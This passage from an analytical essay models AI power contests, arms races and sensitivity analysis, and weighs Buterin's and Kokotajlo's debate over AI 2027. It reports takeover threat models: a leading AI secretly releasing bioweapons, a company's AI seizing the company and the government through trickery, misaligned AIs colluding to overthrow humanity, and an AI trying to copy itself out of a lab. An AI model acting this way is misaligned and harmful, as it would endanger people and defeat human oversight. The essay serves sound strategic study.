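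In the last row, "the lead doubles" means that the ratio doubles, from 1.3 to 2.6. With a reinvestment exponent of 2 and no copying, this would happen by the time each rival had grown about 2.7-fold. The phrase could also mean that the gap doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 units. In that case the ratio rises only to 1.6, and the leader's chance at m = 3 is 72 per cent instead of 90.

### Changing several assumptions together

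A table like this can mislead when assumptions interact. At m = 10, a defence multiplier of 2 cuts the leader's chance from 93 per cent to 1 per cent. But if the lead also doubles, to 2.6, the leader has more than the 2 units it needs in the first fight, and its chance returns to 93 per cent.

According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, changing one factor at a time is the most popular way of testing models. Saltelli (2016) calculates that this method leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored in a model with ten factors. With two factors, the combinations form a square, and moving one factor at a time from the centre stays within the circle that just fits inside it. The circle misses about a fifth of the square, in the corners, where both factors are far from their usual values. With ten factors, almost all of the space is in the corners.

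Changing one factor at a time is common in the fields that study contests. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed 18 papers in economics and finance and counted eight sensitivity analyses that did this and five that changed several factors together. There is little excuse for it with a model as small as the one here, since a spreadsheet can calculate every combination.

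### A checklist for someone else's assessment

1. What is capability measured in? The analyst has skipped this if one actor is "30 per cent ahead" and no unit follows. With capture, the unit has to be one in which spoils add up. A leader with 2.2 units at m = 1 beats a single rival as often as one with 1.3 units at m = 3, but if each conquest adds 1 unit, its chance of beating all twenty is 10 per cent instead of 60.

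2. Why this contest function? Be suspicious if the formula appears without a reason, because Hwang found no consensus on whether the ratio or the difference form is more plausible. Suppose k in the difference form is set to give the leader the same 69 per cent chance against one rival as m = 3. Its chance of beating the twenty one by one is then 66 per cent, close to the ratio form's 60. If everyone's capability grows tenfold, the difference form gives over 99.9 per cent and the ratio form still gives 60.

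3. Where does m come from? A single value, with no source and no range, means that the analyst probably chose it for convenience. A careful assessment gives the value at which the conclusion changes. Here the leader's chance of beating the twenty one by one passes 50 per cent at an m of about 2.4, which lies between Hwang's two estimates for battles.

4. Who fights whom? Look for a chance of beating one rival that turns, a few sentences later, into a claim about dominating all of them. At m = 3 the leader beats one rival 69 per cent of the time, which is compatible with anything from 0.03 to 60 per cent against the twenty.

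5. Is the result a chance or a share? At m = 10, the leader's 41 per cent in the contest of all against all could mean a market in which it has 41 per cent of sales and each rival has 3 per cent. It could also mean a war that somebody wins outright. An assessment that moves between "wins" and "gets" without comment has not decided.

6. What can the winner use afterwards? Words like "absorbs" and "takes over", with no estimate of how much survives the fight or what it costs to control, are the usual sign that nobody asked.

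7. Does defence have an advantage, and what does it multiply? If attacker and defender could swap places without changing the numbers, the analyst has assumed that it has none. A "twofold advantage" is also incomplete. At m = 10, doubling the defenders' capability leaves the leader with a 1 per cent chance of beating the twenty one by one, but doubling their odds in each fight leaves it with 87 per cent.

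8. When does the contest happen? An assessment that applies today's edge to a conflict ten years away has left out growth and copying.

9. Do the rivals ever react? They don't if they are as weak and as separate in the last fight as they were in the first. The opposite mistake is to assume that they will unite without asking who can reach whom, or who would go first.

10. Could somebody other than the leader win everything? If the only figure is the leader's chance, a low number may look like a balance when it only means that the eventual hegemon is hard to predict.

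11. Did the analyst change several assumptions at once? If each row of the sensitivity table changes only one, try the combination that would hurt the conclusion most.

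## What arguments about AI and power assume

People who argue about AI and the balance of power seldom state a contest function, but their conclusions depend on one. Those conclusions also depend on how much a winner can capture, whether leads grow and how the other actors respond.

Musk's claim that nobody could have an AI superpower if everyone had AI holds only if the winning curve is flat enough that a small lead in capability gives only a small advantage in the chance of winning. Altman's claim that a good majority can contain a few bad actors can hold even if the curve is steep, but only if the majority acts together. Suppose one bad actor has ten times the capability of each of 99 good ones. At m = 3, the bad actor beats any one of them 99.9 per cent of the time, but beats all of them together only about once in a thousand contests.

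### Buterin's case for keeping up

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superhuman. In its darker ending, the leading system secretly infects most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030, triggers the weapons all at once and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that in this ending the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

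He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, which together make an 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out. Without the warnings, the cut would be only sixfold and measles would still spread. These are rough guesses, and an attacker who designed a germ four times as infectious would cancel out the cleaner air. Still, the example shows how a defender can be safe without matching the attacker's capability.

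Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail should be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he doesn't expect the defenders to win cleanly. Suppose the AI controls 95 per cent of all resources and would lose a tenth of what it has if an attack failed. It would gain on average from attacking for the last 5 per cent only if its chance of success were above about 66 per cent. If it controlled only half of all resources, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough. This deterrent is weaker if the AI sees the remaining humans as a threat, because removing them is then worth more to it than the resources they hold.

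Buterin says his defences work only if local authorities control physical security, the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and that AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor. He is more optimistic about hacking, because he expects developers with good public tools to find nearly all the important flaws before they release their software.

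Buterin's answer to persuasion is an AI on each person's own device that is loyal to that person and checks what they read. The contest would then be between a superintelligent persuader and a person helped by a slightly less intelligent analyser. Zuckerberg's lawyer example doesn't cover this case. Buterin's argument assumes that the slightly better AI would not win too often.

Much depends on how many times the persuader can try. If the analyser catches 99 per cent of attempts, a person who faces 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of falling for at least one. Winning over most of a parliament at once is much harder, unless the members' analysers all share a weakness.

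Buterin's argument also depends on growth. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described two ways that could happen. One is growth faster than exponential, which corresponds to a reinvestment exponent above 1. The other is a single large leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, that may let whoever makes it first take over everything. The growth model doesn't cover such leaps.

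Buterin proposes helping others keep up through open models and public investment in AI. He would still prefer superintelligence to arrive later, and he doesn't think that making a frontier model open justifies speeding up its development.

### Whether any rivals would be left

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. He agrees that building one AI hegemon and hoping it is well-behaved is a bad plan, and would prefer that countries govern the technology jointly. But he doubts the second-strongest AI would be available to help. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors, until two centres of power remain, one American and one Chinese. If those two made a deal, they could exclude everyone else.

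Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to the loyal analyser. American leaders would need one nearly as good as the leading American AI, and only the Chinese project would have anything close. In the scenario, the Chinese AI is untrustworthy too, and Americans wouldn't trust a Chinese analyser anyway. So Buterin assumes that several capable developers survive and that at least one of them has built a trustworthy AI, while Kokotajlo assumes that the leaders capture their rivals before any open conflict starts.

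Kokotajlo accepts that good defences could prevent a sudden knockout, but not that they could prevent defeat. In his example, France would have to hold off an enormous army of robots made in the United States and China, even if nobody could hack its power grid. If France had a twentieth as many robots, each would have to be 400 times as effective as an opposing robot to make the sides equal under Lanchester's square law, and 20 times as effective even under the linear law.

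Lukas Finnveden replied in the same discussion that Buterin's condition about local control is meant to rule out a single army of that kind. He doubted that police forces with AI could resist a national military, but thought a government might buy its military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. He worried more that all these systems could be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They might then overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

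Tom Davidson objected that any of the AIs could inform on the others for a reward. Humans can promise rewards through courts and contracts, while AIs planning a coup must rely on the promises of fellow lawbreakers. Suppose three AIs have an even chance of succeeding and would then share everything equally. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, informing is worthwhile only if people offer it more than a sixth of everything. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, about 8 per cent is enough.

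Finnveden thought it unlikely that people would credibly offer an AI a large part of all future resources. He also thought people might eventually be unable to judge which AIs were telling the truth. Davidson's argument is stronger while humans can still check an accusation, for instance by finding that an AI has tried to copy itself out of the laboratory. Both treat the number of AIs as less important than which side each one would join. Ten equally strong AIs are balanced if they restrain each other, but humans have little protection if the AIs act together.

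### A small lead while progress is fast

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is an ability, so an actor can have one without using it. In the original scenario, a single project's AI improves itself so quickly that everyone else is left behind. This argument requires hardly any decisiveness. Even at m = 1, an actor with a thousand times the capability of each of 100 rivals would beat all of them together 91 per cent of the time. With ten times each rival's capability, it would win only 9 per cent of the time. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on growth, which has to turn a small lead into an enormous one before anyone can copy the leader or combine against it.

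In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that gradual progress could have the same result. His later correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, restates the argument and withdraws one of its steps. He finds it plausible that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world. If AI brings similar changes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so he thought a company might well start with one and keep it.

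The mistake was to treat a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a company has 150 secret ideas and its follower gains 50 new ideas a year, so the company is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 500 ideas a year, and 150 secrets put the company less than four months ahead. It would need 1,500 secrets to stay three years ahead.

| Pace of progress | Leader's lead | Lead needed to dominate |
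|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3 years | 30 years |
| Ten times as fast, same lead in years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Ten times as fast, same number of secrets | 0.3 years | 3 years |

The original argument depended on the lead staying the same in years. If the number of secrets stays the same instead, the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs.

The outcome depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the lead in years stays fixed, as it does in the growth model without copying. If the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, its rivals get them too and that lead shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo still guesses, without offering a calculation for the figure, that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage.

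He also thinks people picture the wrong contest. He imagines a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, with AI's help, rather than fighting a war against the country. In his scenario, the company's own AI may have already taken over the company.

This version of the argument assumes that the winner captures almost all of the loser's capability. If a company with 1 unit of capability gains control of a state with 25, it has 26 units after a single political contest, including an army it didn't have to build. Comparing the company's initial capability with the rest of the world's would therefore miss the danger. The argument's weak point is that a government's power depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey.

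Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race to artificial general intelligence would let a country dominate the losers completely. This doubt is compatible with their earlier warning about AI and nuclear deterrence. A winner that could destroy its rivals' missiles might dominate them, but a country can panic over losing its deterrent long before it has actually lost it. *Against racing to AGI* therefore argues against racing both because the prize is smaller than people expect and because the danger on the way to it is greater.

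### Races in which the slightest lead wins

A formal model of an AI race needs a contest function, and the choice of function affects the results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In their model, the team with the best performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that this rule leaves no room for luck in research, and use the logistic difference form instead.

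In their model, each of two states has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so full safety lowers performance by one unit. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on the decisiveness k, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call m. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance that doing so doesn't cause a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both. At k = 6, a state that chooses s = 0.9 wins 65 per cent of the time against a fully safe rival of equal capability.

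If the states know they are equally capable, the best safety level is easy to work out. Giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning at a rate of k/4, and winning is worth η·s more than losing. It also makes a win less safe, and the state wins half the time. The gain and the loss are equal when

(k/4) × η × s = 1/2

so s = 2/(k·η), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when η is 0.9. Its last column is for a state that both sides know to be 0.9 units ahead.

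| Decisiveness (k) | Equal rivals | Leader 0.9 units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 26% | 10% |
| 6 | 63% | 17% |
| 20 | 89% | 14% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows the rule of Armstrong and colleagues. Between equal rivals, making the contest steeper never reduces the danger, because cutting corners becomes more likely to bring victory. With a large gap between rivals, the danger rises and then falls as the contest gets steeper. At k = 6 the follower still has an 18 per cent chance of winning and takes only 30 per cent of full precautions. If the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

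This also explains why Emery-Xu and colleagues reverse part of the earlier result. *Racing to the precipice* found that danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. But rivals can learn either that they are level, which makes them reckless, or that they are far apart, which usually calms them down. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than secrecy when k was below about 6 and more dangerous when k was above that. A government deciding whether to publish its progress would therefore need at least a rough estimate of k, which nobody has made for AI.

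Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a contest becomes more decisive as researchers become surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States was spending heavily and taking greater risks. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which raised the enmity and the stakes. The example fits their theory, but it doesn't show that greater decisiveness caused these changes in behavior.

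*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a logistic function, but gives each of two states only two choices. A state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which adds 0.15 units to its performance but brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The paper's uncertainty σ is the inverse of decisiveness k, so σ = 0.1 means k = 10 and σ = 0.2 means k = 5. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

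If the other state pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp[−0.15k]) × (the other state's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

The table gives some thresholds from this formula and from their similar formula for a rival that keeps racing.

| Threshold for C when W = 1 | k = 10 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states: each will pause if the other does | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal states: each will pause even if the other races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
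| Leader 0.2 units ahead: follower will pause if the leader does | 3.6 | 1.6 |

In this model, restraint is easier when the contest is less decisive, that is, when k is lower. Suppose a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. At k = 5, two equal states both pause, whatever each expects the other to do. At k = 10, they pause only if each trusts the other to pause. If one state is 0.2 units ahead at k = 10, the leader prefers to pause but the follower races to overtake it.

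Doubts about the value of winning also lower the first threshold. At k = 10, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers it from 1.6 to 0.8, about as much as halving the decisiveness does. The argument of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum matters most here. Dung also co-wrote the newer paper, which cites their doubt but sets W to 1 in two of its three main examples.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures uncertainty about which of two states will reach superintelligence first, because one of them always wins, however large σ is. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the model would need a third outcome, in which neither state wins, to represent that. They also argue that rising public and expert concern is making a pause more likely. That might not follow, because the thresholds compare the harm from a catastrophe with the value of winning, and a government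 could come to see both as larger.

All three models end at the first victory. Capabilities are fixed from the start, the winner gains nothing to use in a later contest, and the modeller chooses how much the loser suffers. The models therefore can't show that the winner would dominate, though they can explain why rivals might take risks to win. They also suggest that spreading capability can be dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. If each of 20 developers independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent.

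### What widely shared assistance would equalise

If everyone gets the same AI assistant, the effect depends partly on whether it adds to people's existing capability or multiplies it. Suppose two litigants have 4 units and 1 unit of legal capability. The assistant could add 10 units to each if it does most of the work alone, or multiply each one's capability by 10 if it makes their existing lawyers, records and money more effective. The table gives the stronger litigant's chance of winning.

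| Effect of the assistant | Capabilities | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4 and 1 | 94% | 65% |
| Adds 10 to each | 14 and 11 | 62% | 65% |
| Multiplies each by 10 | 40 and 10 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Multiplies the stronger by 20, the weaker by 10 | 80 and 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

In the ratio form, giving both litigants the same AI assistant helps the weaker one a lot if it adds a fixed amount to each side's strength, but not at all if it multiplies both strengths by the same factor. In the difference form, adding the same amount to both sides changes nothing, and multiplying both strengths greatly harms the weaker litigant's chances. Zuckerberg's claim that justice would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer is therefore most plausible where people mainly lack knowledge and only relative strength matters. For example, a tenant who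 can't afford a solicitor may need only someone to read the lease and explain the law.

The last row describes a litigant who can pay for more computing power than their opponent. Both have access to the same model, but the first can run more copies of it, run each copy for longer and check more precedents.

Between states, an AI assistant is more likely to multiply the capability each already has. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute a state's capability to factors such as GDP and military spending, and Roussel and colleagues list computing power, research progress and GDP. Giving every government the same assistant would not redistribute any of these. In Kokotajlo's example, France also has AI but lacks the factories. Sharing an assistant does not equalize private data either. If two shops use the same AI to plan their orders, the one with ten years of sales records will probably plan better.

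Equal access to AI can also leave control over it unequal. If a hundred million people use one company's assistant, they may have very similar capabilities, but the company can change or withdraw them all at once. Buterin therefore wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, and wants local authorities to avoid depending on a single supplier. An analyst counting independent actors should count the organisations that can change how the AI behaves, as well as the people who use it. If all 500 members of a parliament rely on the same analyser to defend against persuasion, a persuader that finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness against every member.

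Shared assistance could still protect weaker actors if it helped them work together. It could translate between allies, make their equipment compatible and show who was failing to contribute. In the earlier example, a leader with 3 units faces five allies with 1 unit each. If poor coordination leaves the allies with half of their combined capability, the leader wins 67 per cent of the time at m = 4. If better coordination let them use 70 per cent of it, the leader would win 35 per cent of the time, although nobody's own capability had changed. However, the leader would have the same assistant and could use it to divide the allies, for example by working out which one to bribe.
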